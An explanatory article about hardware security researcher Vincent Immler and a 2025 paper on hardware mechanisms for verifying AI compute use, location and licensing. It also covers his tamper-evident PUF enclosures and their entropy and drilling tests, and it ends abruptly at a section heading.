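# Vincent Immler and hardware-enabled verification of AI development

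## Vincent Immler, the 2025 paper and the concepts it uses

Vincent Immler is a hardware security researcher and an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Oregon State University. He designs enclosures that reveal physical tampering with the electronics inside. In 2025 he and nine co-authors examined whether the chips that train large AI models could supply trustworthy evidence about their own use. Their paper, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025), uses the term hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) for a function that serves an AI policy goal and is either built into AI hardware or runs on the hardware's existing security features. A HEM might report how much computation a chip has performed, or stop the chip from working without a valid license.

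Consumer products already contain functions of this kind. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives examples. The iPhone's hardware keeps people from installing unauthorized apps, and many multiplayer games rely on the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip in the player's computer, to prevent cheating. AI chips, the processors made for training and running large AI models, have many of the same building blocks. However, they generally lack protection against a well-funded attacker who can work on the hardware in a laboratory, and Immler's specialty is relevant to this problem.

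### Immler's career

Immler studied IT security at Ruhr University Bochum, where he earned a bachelor's degree in 2010 and a master's in 2013. From October 2013 to March 2019 he worked on industry projects at Fraunhofer AISEC, an applied research institute near Munich, while doing a doctorate in hardware security at TU Munich, which he completed in 2019. He then worked as a cryptanalysis expert at the Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector (ZITiS), a German agency that serves law enforcement and intelligence. He moved to Oregon State in December 2021. According to his own web page, *Vincent Immler*, he has taught a course there on physical attacks and countermeasures.

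His research covers both attack and defense, including side-channel analysis (inferring a device's secrets from its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions), keys derived from random manufacturing variations, and anti-tamper enclosures. A paper on one such enclosure won the best paper award at a leading hardware security symposium in 2018. The publication index rankdblp lists 27 items under *Vincent Immler* between 2012 and 2025, most of them in hardware security and cryptography venues. The 2025 paper appears to be his only one with co-authors from AI policy organizations.

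### The paper's origin and Immler's part in it

The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop that brought together researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. Its first three authors, Aidan O'Gara of Oxford, Gabriel Kulp of the RAND Corporation and Oregon State, and Will Hodgkins of the Center for AI Safety, declare equal contributions. Immler is the fifth of ten authors. The group posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in 2025. On July 19 of that year, it had a ten-minute spotlight at a workshop on technical AI governance, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The program entry lists all ten authors and no individual speaker.

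The 2025 paper is a survey and research agenda. For each of four mechanisms, it describes how the mechanism might work, how someone might attack it and which questions remain open. It reports no new experiments, so its judgments of feasibility rest on earlier literature and the authors' expertise.

The sections are unsigned, so there is no sure way to tell which sentences Immler wrote. The passages on enclosures are closest to his own work. They cite his 2018 paper twice, once for a mesh that senses intrusion and once for deriving a key from the enclosure itself. But he may not have drafted them, since Kulp also has an Oregon State affiliation. Immler has made no known individual statement on AI governance, so the joint paper is the evidence for his views. His co-authorship suggests that he accepts its general argument, though not necessarily that he would defend every policy suggestion in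 it.

Immler (2021) observed, in the abstract of a talk at Oregon State, that the newest chips cost more and more to make while their basic physical properties had hardly changed, so the cost of breaking their security had stayed mostly constant. He also complained that expensive development and a long time to market hold back countermeasures. The joint paper raises a similar concern about delays, rating mechanisms that require a new chip design as less promising because such designs could take several years to reach production. But it differs from his 2021 account of the cost of attacks, reporting that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper.

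### Why govern chips at all

O'Gara and colleagues begin with the premise that AI progress depends on computing power. According to figures they cite from the research group Epoch AI, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade. Data and algorithms matter too, but they are information that people can copy and send around the world at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object in one place, so an inspector can count it, and two companies cannot use it at the same time. Steering AI development through its chips and data centers is called compute governance.

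A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain, among them Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment. Most of them are in the United States or allied countries. A small number of firms could therefore put a verification mechanism into nearly every new AI chip. The side effects on other electronics should be small, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end data-center AI chips.

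All of this holds only while dangerous systems need large numbers of specialized chips. The authors concede that many of their proposals would no longer be sufficient if developers could train such systems on consumer devices. A more immediate problem is that factories still make AI chips without HEMs, and every year of delay adds to the stock of chips that are harder to govern. This is also why the authors want the research done before anyone settles on a policy. They present HEMs as tools that governments and developers may later choose whether to use.

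They set four goals for large-scale AI computing:

- It should be governable, so that access depends on following shared rules, which the authors expect democratic nations to agree.
- It should be verifiable, so that outsiders can check a developer's claims about how it used its chips. A developer that suspects its rivals of breaking the rules has a reason to break them too.
- It should be secure against skilled attackers with plenty of money.
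- It should preserve privacy, so that the checks do not expose trade secrets or turn into a means of surveillance.

Verification conflicts with privacy because inspectors want to see more than companies want to show. Much of the paper's technical content is meant to ease this conflict by letting a chip prove one fact about a computation while keeping the rest hidden.

### Keys, signatures and protected hardware

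Public-key cryptography uses a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The system works much like a mailbox with a slot. Anyone who knows the address can drop a letter in, but only the person with the key can take the letters out.

A digital signature uses the key pair the other way round. It works like a signet ring, whose seal only the owner can press but anyone who knows the design can recognize. Unlike a seal, the signature also depends on the content of the message. A device computes a signature $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$ from its private key $sk$ and a message $m$. The recipient runs $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$ with the public key $pk$, and the check fails if someone has altered $m$ or signed with a different key.

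Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own state or activity. For example, if an electricity meter signed each reading before sending it to the utility, the householder could pass the message along but could not change the number without invalidating the signature. An AI chip might sign a count of its clock cycles or the version of the firmware it is running. CNAS notes that Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

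The signature establishes where the reading came from. If the householder runs a wire around the meter, the meter will put a valid signature on a number that is too low. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about the cryptographic modules in AI chips, which can process an input correctly but can't help if someone has already corrupted it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that protects running programs and their data from being read or altered. Cloud companies use TEEs to run customers' software without being able to see the customers' data. The 2025 paper extends the idea to audits, in which a regulator's test would run on a company's model inside the TEE without the regulator seeing the model or the company seeing the test. Existing TEEs are still some way from being suitable for this. Researchers have found leaks in them, and their physical security does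 not address an untrusted operator with sole control of the hardware.

All these tools need a secret that the device can keep. A physical unclonable function (PUF) produces one from tiny, random manufacturing variations that the manufacturer can't reproduce. A circuit can measure these variations when the device starts up and compute a key from them, so the device doesn't have to store a permanent copy that a thief could find. One common kind of PUF uses a chip's memory cells and doesn't protect the rest of the chip against tampering. Immler works on tamper-evident PUF enclosures, which use variations in the cover around the device. Damage to the cover changes the measurements, and the key is lost.

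### Five words for tampering

The paper distinguishes five terms for protection against physical interference. The everyday examples here are additions.

| Term | Meaning in the 2025 paper | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-tamper | Any measure that makes physical tampering more difficult | Screws with an unusual head on an appliance |
| Tamper-proof | Makes tampering impossible within the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker | A bank vault, if the only burglars around carry hand tools |
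| Tamper-resistant | Raises the cost beyond the budget of some relevant attackers but not all | A bicycle lock |
| Tamper-evident | Does not prevent tampering, but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply | The pop-up button on a jam jar lid |
| Tamper-respondent | Reacts to detected tampering, for example by deleting keys | A cash case that sprays dye on the banknotes when a thief forces it |

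Whether a device is "tamper-proof" depends on which attackers are considered, so it can stop qualifying when a better-equipped attacker is added. According to the 2025 paper, some research will need more rigorous definitions, and the paper's own usage supports this. It introduces a memory that wipes itself when attacked as tamper-respondent and two sentences later calls it tamper-proof, a far stronger claim. The name "tamper-evident PUF enclosure" is also imprecise. Tamper-evident packaging relies on someone inspecting it, whereas this type of enclosure withholds the key from the device after tampering even if nobody inspects it.

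### When the owner is the attacker

Much of hardware security has protected users, for instance by keeping outsiders away from their private data. A chip that reports on its user's compliance with a rule must instead be secured against that user, who may have a reason to defeat it. CNAS uses "adversary" broadly enough to include an ordinary company trying to evade a regulation. Phone makers and game publishers have dealt with the same problem for years, but few players would spend a fortune on cheating, while a company or a government might if undetected cheating brought a large commercial or military advantage.

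An attacker who owns the chip also has time and privacy. The owner can open the case, cut the power or send the chip to a laboratory, and can attack it with the failure-analysis methods that semiconductor makers use to find manufacturing defects. Someone who copies the private key can then sign false reports that pass every mathematical check. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues treat physical protection as a requirement for all four of their mechanisms.

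How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. The 2025 paper uses three settings from the CNAS report. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

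Funders have drawn practical conclusions from this division. In Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals worth $2 million to $10 million, the grantmaker argues that HEMs are most useful against covert adversaries. Minimal adversaries, such as typical private companies, are in its view verifiable without them, and overt ones, such as rival states, would probably succeed in tampering anyway. A simple inequality restates the reasoning. Let $s$ be the chance that tampering succeeds, $G$ the gain from success, $C$ the cost of the attempt, $p$ the chance of detection and $L$ the loss that follows detection. Tampering pays only if

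$$sG > C + pL.$$

Tamper-evident seals and inspections work by raising $p$, which deters a covert adversary because $L$ is large. For an open adversary, $L$ is close to zero, so the defender has to lower $s$ or raise $C$, which is much harder to engineer.

Longview offers this as a judgment about what to fund and gives no measurements of attack costs. O'Gara and colleagues want stronger protection that could potentially hold against state-level attackers, and they think HEMs might be most valuable where legal remedies cannot be trusted, such as between governments that have made an agreement about AI. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a state that secretly breaks an agreement it wants to preserve has much to lose from exposure and so counts as a covert adversary. If that state stops caring about the agreement, it becomes an open adversary that still has the chips.

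## How AI chips could report and limit their own use

O'Gara and colleagues describe four mechanisms. Three mainly supply evidence of how much a chip has computed, which other chips it worked with and where it is. The fourth, offline licensing, limits the chip's use. An outside body signs a permit, and the chip checks it before working at full speed.

### Counting the work in a training run

In compute accounting, the simplest form of verifiable training and inference, each chip reports how much work it has done. The idea is older than the 2025 paper. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) already listed high-precision compute measurement among the hardware mechanisms that could support a developer's claims. O'Gara and colleagues describe a process with five steps:

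1. The chip generates a key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the verifier (a regulator or an auditor) receives the public key before the measurements start.
2. Meters on the chip count clock cycles, arithmetic operations or some other indicator of work.
3. A TEE collects the counts, which keeps the operator's software from changing them on the way.
4. The security module signs the counts with the private key.
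5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key.

A valid signature proves that a particular chip produced a particular count. It doesn't prove that the counts cover the whole training run. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second; suppose it averages 40% of that during training. A run of $10^{26}$ operations on 25,000 such chips then takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{25{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 10^7 \text{ seconds},$$

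or about 116 days, and each chip signs for $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations. If the developer hands over only 20,000 of the 25,000 reports, the total comes to $8 \times 10^{25}$. Every signature is valid, and yet the run appears to stay below $10^{26}$.

It is also unclear what the meters should count. O'Gara and colleagues adapt a list of candidates from a 2024 RAND report led by Kulp:

| Quantity | Work it points to |
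|---|---|
| Floating-point arithmetic | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Integer arithmetic | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Memory transfers | Moving model weights, intermediate results and training data |
| Traffic over fast chip-to-chip links | Training or running a model across many chips |
| Traffic to the server's main processor | Saving copies of the model, loading data, distributed training |
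| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the owner uses the hardware |

James Petrie, one of the ten authors, argued in 2024 for using clock cycles as the only metric, because they are easy to track and carry a lower risk of tampering. But a cycle count gives only an upper limit on the work done, because a chip's clock keeps running while the arithmetic units wait for data. In the example above, that limit would be 2.5 times the true figure.

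The authors are not certain that compute accounting needs a TEE. The extra encryption may slow the chip down too much, and secure meters combined with a small cryptographic module might be enough. A separate monitoring processor next to the AI chip would not slow the chip down, but nobody yet knows how much of the chip's internal state it would have to read, and greater access would increase how much it could leak.

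### Identifying the kind of work

The same number of operations could go into a weather simulation or a language model. Workload classification is meant to distinguish AI from other computing, and training from everyday use of a finished model. In frontier training, many chips run steadily near their peak and exchange data in patterns typical of a model split across them. Engineers could write rules to detect this behavior, or train a classifier on data from chips and network switches.

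The signature covers only the measurements, so the verifier still has to interpret them and judge what the chips were probably used for. An operator could disguise the profile with irrelevant computation or divide the work among several cloud providers. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how well any set of indicators would withstand such efforts.

Detailed workload verification is more ambitious and aims to establish facts about the model or its training data, for example that the data contained nothing relevant to building weapons, or that the developer ran a certain safety evaluation. The auditor's program runs inside a TEE, which signs the result. In a related proposal by Yonadav Shavit from 2023, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training. A verifier can later repeat short stretches of training and check whether they lead from one snapshot to the next.

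Scale makes this difficult. When a cluster splits a model into stages, only some of the chips handle the input data, so evidence from one TEE covers only part of the run. Covering the whole run would require combining evidence from many TEEs, and even that would not rule out further training on other chips.

The compute accounts that developers have begun to publish rely on company records rather than readings from the chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes its own figures on how it allocates compute, which it plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its workloads in GPU-hours, along with details such as the user, the model and the type of work. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development,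 but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Signed meter readings would make the hours in such a log harder to falsify, but would help much less in verifying the other details, since a meter cannot show whether the work was research or service to customers.

### The compute threshold

Compute accounting helps a regulator only if the amount of compute is a fair guide to risk. The 2025 paper's main example of a threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report any system trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, uses the same threshold.

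By late 2026, a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations no longer reliably identified the strongest models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes the later stages of training and called the finding bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

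Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. Nesov also guessed that new training methods in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute. If so, a model that needed $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations with the older methods would need only $10^{26}$ with the new ones. The older model would be well above a fixed threshold of $10^{26}$, but an equally capable model trained with the new methods would be right at it.

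Anthropic has responded by asking for a lower limit. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said it had treated $10^{26}$ as a starting point when it supported SB 53 and had recommended $10^{25}$ since June 2026. McCandlish also wanted rules to take into account what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Under the assumptions used above, a run of $10^{25}$ operations would take 2,500 H100s 116 days, or 25,000 H100s less than 12 days. A lower threshold therefore covers smaller clusters, which are more numerous and easier to hide, and further gains in efficiency would push the threshold down again.

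This weakens the case for thresholds more than the case for meters, because a regulator can change a threshold without changing any hardware, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a regulator would want other evidence besides an accurate count. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan sees drawbacks in that measure too. Pretraining loss is also a property of the model, so an outsider would need something like detailed workload verification to check it.

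### Which chips worked together

Verifiable cluster configuration addresses the 5,000 missing reports in the earlier example. If chips or network equipment supply signed records of their connections, an auditor can compare these with the developer's list and ask for any missing reports. The same functions could cap the size of a cluster, though O'Gara and colleagues would reserve caps for cases where the risk is high enough and the law allows them.

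They consider two ways to set a cap. One is to fix the set of chips, which come in a pod with fast internal links and only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. Each chip accepts data only from others in its pod, and a hardware root of trust, the component on which the system's other security checks depend, guards against changed firmware or added chips. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, so there has to be a safe way to replace one.

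An adjustable cap limits how many chips can connect without fixing which ones. Each chip carries a cryptographic ID, checks the ID of any other chip before exchanging data, and stops connecting when it reaches its limit. A regulator can raise or lower the limit with an authorized instruction. This makes the system more flexible, but it also creates a new vulnerability, because an attacker could lift the cap with a false instruction.

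Engineers also have to decide where to place the check. Management software covers the whole cluster, but the owner runs it. Switches and network cards cover only the devices directly connected to them. Encrypted links between chips could avoid both problems. If every AI chip encrypts what it sends, other chips need the right keys to use the data, and whoever issues the keys can control how many chips work together.

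Some of the necessary hardware already exists, because cloud customers want it for confidential computing, the commercial use of TEEs. The H100 can encrypt traffic over PCIe, the general-purpose connection to a server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues expected confidential computing across several GPUs to also require encryption on NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. Nvidia advertises NVLink encryption for its later Blackwell chips. In January 2026 it presented the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, as its first system with confidential computing across the whole rack.

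These products don't give a regulator any control over the keys. They also cover much less than a full training cluster. The 25,000 chips in the example would fill almost 350 such racks, so capping the whole run would require protected links between racks as well.

Spreading training over several sites weakens both the fixed set and the adjustable cap. In data-parallel training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on different data. The groups then share their gradients, which are the corrections they have computed for the model. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the gradients take up 20 gigabytes. Sharing them after every training step requires a very fast connection. If the groups share an update of the same size only once every hundred steps, the average traffic falls a hundredfold and a much slower connection may be enough.

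The company Prime Intellect announced in 2024 that it had trained a model of this size across sites around the world. Frontier models are far larger, so the approach may not work for them. If it does, several clusters that each stay within their cap could train one model together. Someone might also connect clusters that a regulator believes are separate by compromising only a few devices, which would be much easier than defeating the protection on every chip. The authors expect distributed training to cause less trouble for location checks and licenses, which apply to each chip individually.

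### Where a chip is

For location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the Internet. The chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a round trip of $t$ milliseconds gives a maximum distance of

$$d_{\max} = \frac{vt}{2},$$

where $v$ is the signal's speed. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 km in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km if the signal traveled through fiber, and within 1,500 km whatever the connection. A cautious verifier would use the larger number, since radio signals travel at almost their vacuum speed.

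How useful that is depends on how far the server is from the territory to be ruled out. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was neither there nor on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under a millisecond to show that it was outside China. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance set by each reply time. Some published protocols still work when an attacker controls up to a certain share of the servers.

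Slow replies only widen the area where the chip could be. If congestion or a deliberate delay stretches the round trip to 20 ms, the radius grows to 3,000 km, and the chip's true position is still inside the circle. A regulator can treat the chip as unverified if the circle reaches a restricted country. This cautious rule can flag honest owners with poor connections, and O'Gara and colleagues list false alarms among the open problems.

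Replies that arrive faster than expected are more dangerous, but only if the verifier relies on typical Internet speeds instead of the physical limit. Using typical speeds gives a tighter estimate of the chip's location, but one that is easier to fool. For example, if the verifier assumes 100 km per millisecond because ordinary traffic takes detours, a 10 ms round trip would place the chip within 500 km, while a chip on a direct private line could be 1,000 km away.

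Satellite signals could make location checks more accurate near borders. Attackers can imitate ordinary GPS signals, but some newer services authenticate their signals. Chip owners would have to install antennas, and the system might need a secure clock near the chip.

None of this works unless the chip's private key stays in the chip. Forwarding the challenge to a distant chip takes time, so it can't make the chip look closer. But the protocol locates the key, not necessarily the chip, so a second device with a copy of the key could sit near the server and answer in the chip's place, with a valid signature and no extra delay. The protocol also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a customer on another continent can rent it over the network.

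Location checks have gone furthest toward commercial use. Nvidia's first version, from 2025, was an optional service that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Converge Digest (2026) reported that the service became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs at the time, and Nvidia said it would continue to check customers' sites in person.

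Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fiber travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so such accuracy would require a nearby server and almost no unexplained delay.

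The service also includes attestation. According to an Nvidia technical post, software on the customer's server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates stored on the device. A remote Nvidia service compares them with the expected values for the chip's firmware and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. A pass shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware. Attestation is available for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, the generation of the H100.

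The post does not explain how the signed measurements relate to the location estimate. According to the post, the software builds on DCGM, an Nvidia management tool. O'Gara and colleagues had listed DCGM among the programs that work well when the owner cooperates but might be easy to circumvent if a government made them compulsory. Nvidia's new requirement is similar, except that a company is imposing it.

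### Licenses that run out

Offline licensing has three parts: a meter, a license that allows a certain amount of work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance is gone. Suppose a regulator issues license number 42 for a chip with the device ID A17. It allows $3.9 \times 10^{15}$ clock cycles, which is 30 days of operation at 1.5 gigahertz. The chip makes three checks before it accepts the license:

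1. **Issuer's signature.** The regulator signed the license with its private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that the owner cannot change. If someone has altered the allowance, the signature no longer fits.
2. **License number.** The chip's last license was number 41, so it accepts 42 and updates its record. If the owner loads number 42 again, the chip refuses it. O'Gara and colleagues mention rejecting only lower numbers, but the chip must also reject an equal one, or the same license would work twice.
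3. **Device ID.** The license names A17, so a copy will not work on any other chip.

When the meter reaches the limit, the chip shuts down, or continues with reduced arithmetic or memory transfers, until the operator loads license 43. An operator can carry the license in as a file, so the method suits data centers that are cut off from the Internet for security. Timed location checks are much harder to use in such data centers.

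A regulator that keeps a record of its licenses can work out the most work each chip could have done, but not what the work was for or where it took place. An owner could also stockpile licenses and use them all at once, unless each license has an expiry date and the chip has a reliable clock. Longer licenses need to be renewed less often but let a stolen chip run for longer. With 30-day licenses, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs more than 3,000 new licenses a day.

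Other products have similar functions. Secure Boot, common on personal computers, checks the signature on a system's firmware and prevents the machine from starting if the firmware is not authentic. Intel On Demand required customers to buy licenses to unlock certain features of its server processors. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licenses for AI chips as still at an early stage.

### Keys, meters and memory

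All four mechanisms depend on a few components that the owner must not be able to manipulate. AI chips already have performance counters for operations, memory access and data transfer, but programmers use them to find faults and improve speed, and can reset them. A secure meter would have to be outside the user's control, except for permitted resets, such as when a license is renewed.

The chip must also keep its totals when it loses power. A monotonic counter can only go up, and it keeps its value when the chip is off. Flash memory can store that value, but it is slow and wears out with frequent writing, so it can't record every arithmetic operation. The paper suggests saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that supplies enough energy to save the latest value if the power fails. For infrequent events such as a new license, the chip could record each one by permanently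 burning a tiny fuse.

Secure memory holds the keys, the device ID and the latest license number. The authors think the standard storage for a chip's configuration data nearly meets the requirements, although HEMs would need stricter security and more frequent rewriting.

The damage from a failure depends on which component fails. A copied chip key or a meter that undercounts affects only one chip's reports and licenses. Anyone who stole the license issuer's private key could license every chip that trusts that key, without touching any hardware. The issuer can keep its key in its own building, but the chips' keys, meters and memory are in the owner's data center.

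## Immler's tamper-evident enclosures and their fit to AI chips

Sealing a chip's keys, meters and memory inside an enclosure is one way to protect them from the chip's owner. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules (HSMs). In a typical HSM, a fine mesh of conducting tracks surrounds the circuit board. A circuit inside checks the mesh continuously and erases the keys if a drill breaks a track.

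This circuit must keep working while the module is unplugged, so it needs a battery. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe the resulting problems in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. Once the manufacturer arms the circuit at the factory, heat, cold or vibration can set off a false alarm. Suppliers therefore tend to ship the modules by priority mail in insulated boxes with gel packs. If the battery runs flat in storage, the keys are lost. HP's Atalla module uses ten batteries, and IBM rates its 4765 module only for temperatures between 10 °C and 35 °C.

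The battery also makes the check less sensitive. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018), Johannes Obermaier and Immler argued that a circuit running on a battery has too little power to make the fine measurements that would best reveal tampering. They wanted more work on tamper-evident PUF enclosures, which don't need a battery because the key doesn't exist while the device is off.

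### From a mesh to a key

*B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018), which won the best paper award at the HOST symposium, presented an envelope of this kind that wraps around the whole device. The envelope needed a custom manufacturing process, so in 2019 the group tried a version that ordinary factories could make. This version has two flexible printed circuits as covers, one above the circuit board and one below.

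Each cover has 16 long electrodes in one layer and 16 more crossing them in the next. Their tracks and the gaps between them are 0.1 mm wide. Where two electrodes cross, they can store a small electric charge. The amount they store at a given voltage, called their capacitance, depends on the exact shape and spacing of the tracks, which vary slightly between covers.

The crossings form 256 measuring points, or nodes. A node's capacitance is about 50 picofarads, and the useful variation is less than 0.3% of that. The circuit therefore measures the difference between two neighboring nodes, which cancels out most of what they have in common and leaves 128 values. When the device starts, it goes through five steps:

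1. The circuit checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the 128 differences and rounds each one to a step on a fixed scale.
3. It computes the key from the rounded values. Correction data stored at the factory helps it to get the same key each time despite small measurement errors.
4. It uses the key to decrypt the device's firmware or other secrets. The main processor can request decryption but never receives the key itself.
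5. While the device runs, the circuit keeps measuring. If a value moves too far or too fast, it erases the decrypted secrets and stops a "heartbeat" signal that the main processor expects.

Drilling through the cover while the power is off sets off no alarm, but the device can't compute its key at the next start.

### How much secret a cover holds

The entropy of a node is a measure, in bits, of how unpredictable its value is. For values that follow a bell curve, it is approximately

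$$H = \log_2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\sqrt{2\pi e}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the values across covers and $\Delta$ is the size of the measurement step. Finer steps give more entropy, but if they are too fine, noise pushes values into the wrong step. Immler and colleagues made each step 6.58 times as wide as the typical noise, which kept errors to at most 0.1% per node at room temperature.

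They measured 115 covers and found a spread of 29.58 femtofarads (fF), with steps of about 3.4 fF. The formula gives

$$H = \log_2\left(\frac{29.58}{3.4} \times 4.13\right) \approx 5.2 \text{ bits}$$

per node, or some 665 bits for the 128 values. The envelope had a smaller spread. Hiller (2018), in *PUF-basierter Tamperschutz für Cyber-Physical Systems*, reported 6.25 fF across 50 foils, with noise of 0.19 fF. The same rule for the step size would give about 4.4 bits per node.

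The figure of 665 bits assumes ideal conditions. The group also put one circuit board and three covers in a climate chamber and varied the temperature from −20 °C to +60 °C. The values drifted, so the steps had to be about twice as wide, and the entropy fell to 4.17 bits per node. Entropy is an average, but an attacker will try the most likely value first. The min-entropy, which measures how predictable that value is, was 3.46 bits per node, so the best single guess at a node's value is right about one time in 11.

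An intact cover has more than 440 bits of min-entropy, far more than a 128-bit key needs. The cover's security depends on how much of that entropy an attacker destroys while breaking in.

### Drilling tests

Immler and colleagues tested seven kinds of drilling attack, some followed by attempts to repair the damage. The guessing times in the table are rough estimates added here, which assume a billion guesses per second and an attacker who can read all the undamaged values.

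| Damage | Nodes changed | Min-entropy destroyed | Time to guess the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | About 80 bits | Tens of millions of years |
| 5 mm hole, attempted repair | 18 | About 62 bits | Over a century |
| 0.3 mm hole, attempted repair | 8 | About 28 bits | Less than a second |

The 80-bit figure may be slightly too high, because multiplying 23 by 3.46 assumes that the nodes are independent. A separate analysis by the group showed that a node's value can be predicted slightly from its neighbors. The century in the second row would shrink to less than two months with a thousand machines, and the owner of an AI data center has many machines.

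The third row is the most serious case. The authors acknowledge that guessing is feasible after a successful repair, although they don't know how an attacker could compromise the device through such a small hole. In every case they reported, a second measurement, of each node's total capacitance, still changed enough to raise an alarm. But an alarm is weaker protection than a lost key, because the key stays lost whatever the attacker does next, while an alarm works only as long as its circuit does. That circuit is inside a chip under the cover, and the authors think it would be hard to disable without doing more damage.

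The tests favored the attacker in some ways, because the researchers knew the design, could switch off its defenses and made some of the repairs before assembly. But they also favored the cover, because the attacker model included only holes of at least 0.3 mm and left out attempts to remove the cover, which the researchers considered impractical. The prototype lacked the hard resin that they would add to a real product.

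Immler and his colleagues wanted their cover to give protection comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a four-level US standard for cryptographic devices. O'Gara and colleagues want protection that might hold against states. In his slides for a 2019 conference, Immler called the cover "only a tiny step" toward enclosures without batteries.

### How many nodes are enough

In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) took Immler's foil as their reference and assumed an attacker who destroys part of it and reads the rest. They calculated that, in a scenario they describe as practical, 128-bit security requires at least 459 measured values, or cells, if the device rounds each one to 3 bits.

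The 2019 cover has only 128 values, but each carries more information because the cover uses about 40 steps per value instead of eight. By the cover's own figures of 3.46 bits per node, a hole would have to change 37 nodes to destroy 128 bits of min-entropy, but an unrepaired 0.3 mm hole could be relied on to change only 23. The cover therefore still falls short of 128 bits, though by less than the factor of 3.6 obtained by counting values alone.

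Maringer and Hiller also showed that 1,400 cells are enough in two cases where the attacker loses 18% or 36% of the values. The 18% figure happens to match the 23 of 128 nodes in the drilling test. These results are limits on what any coding scheme could achieve, and the paper doesn't construct a practical code that reaches them.

### Immler's position in 2021

In November 2021, shortly before he left ZITiS for Oregon State, Immler co-chaired *Anti-tamper protective systems for NATO operations*, an online workshop held by the NATO Science & Technology Organization, and spoke there on "Future-proof access denial systems". "Access denial system" is his term for a security enclosure. He alone wrote the position paper for the talk, so its views are more clearly his own than those in his joint papers.

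Immler noted that ordinary silicon PUFs don't reveal tampering. He also objected that battery-backed designs depend on secrecy, since an attacker who learns how one works may find a way around it. He thought PUF enclosures still needed better materials and better procedures for restarting a device.

His objection to secrecy is relevant to AI agreements because if two rival governments relied on the same enclosure, each would want to examine its design. The enclosure would have to remain secure after both had done so.

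### Heat and repairs

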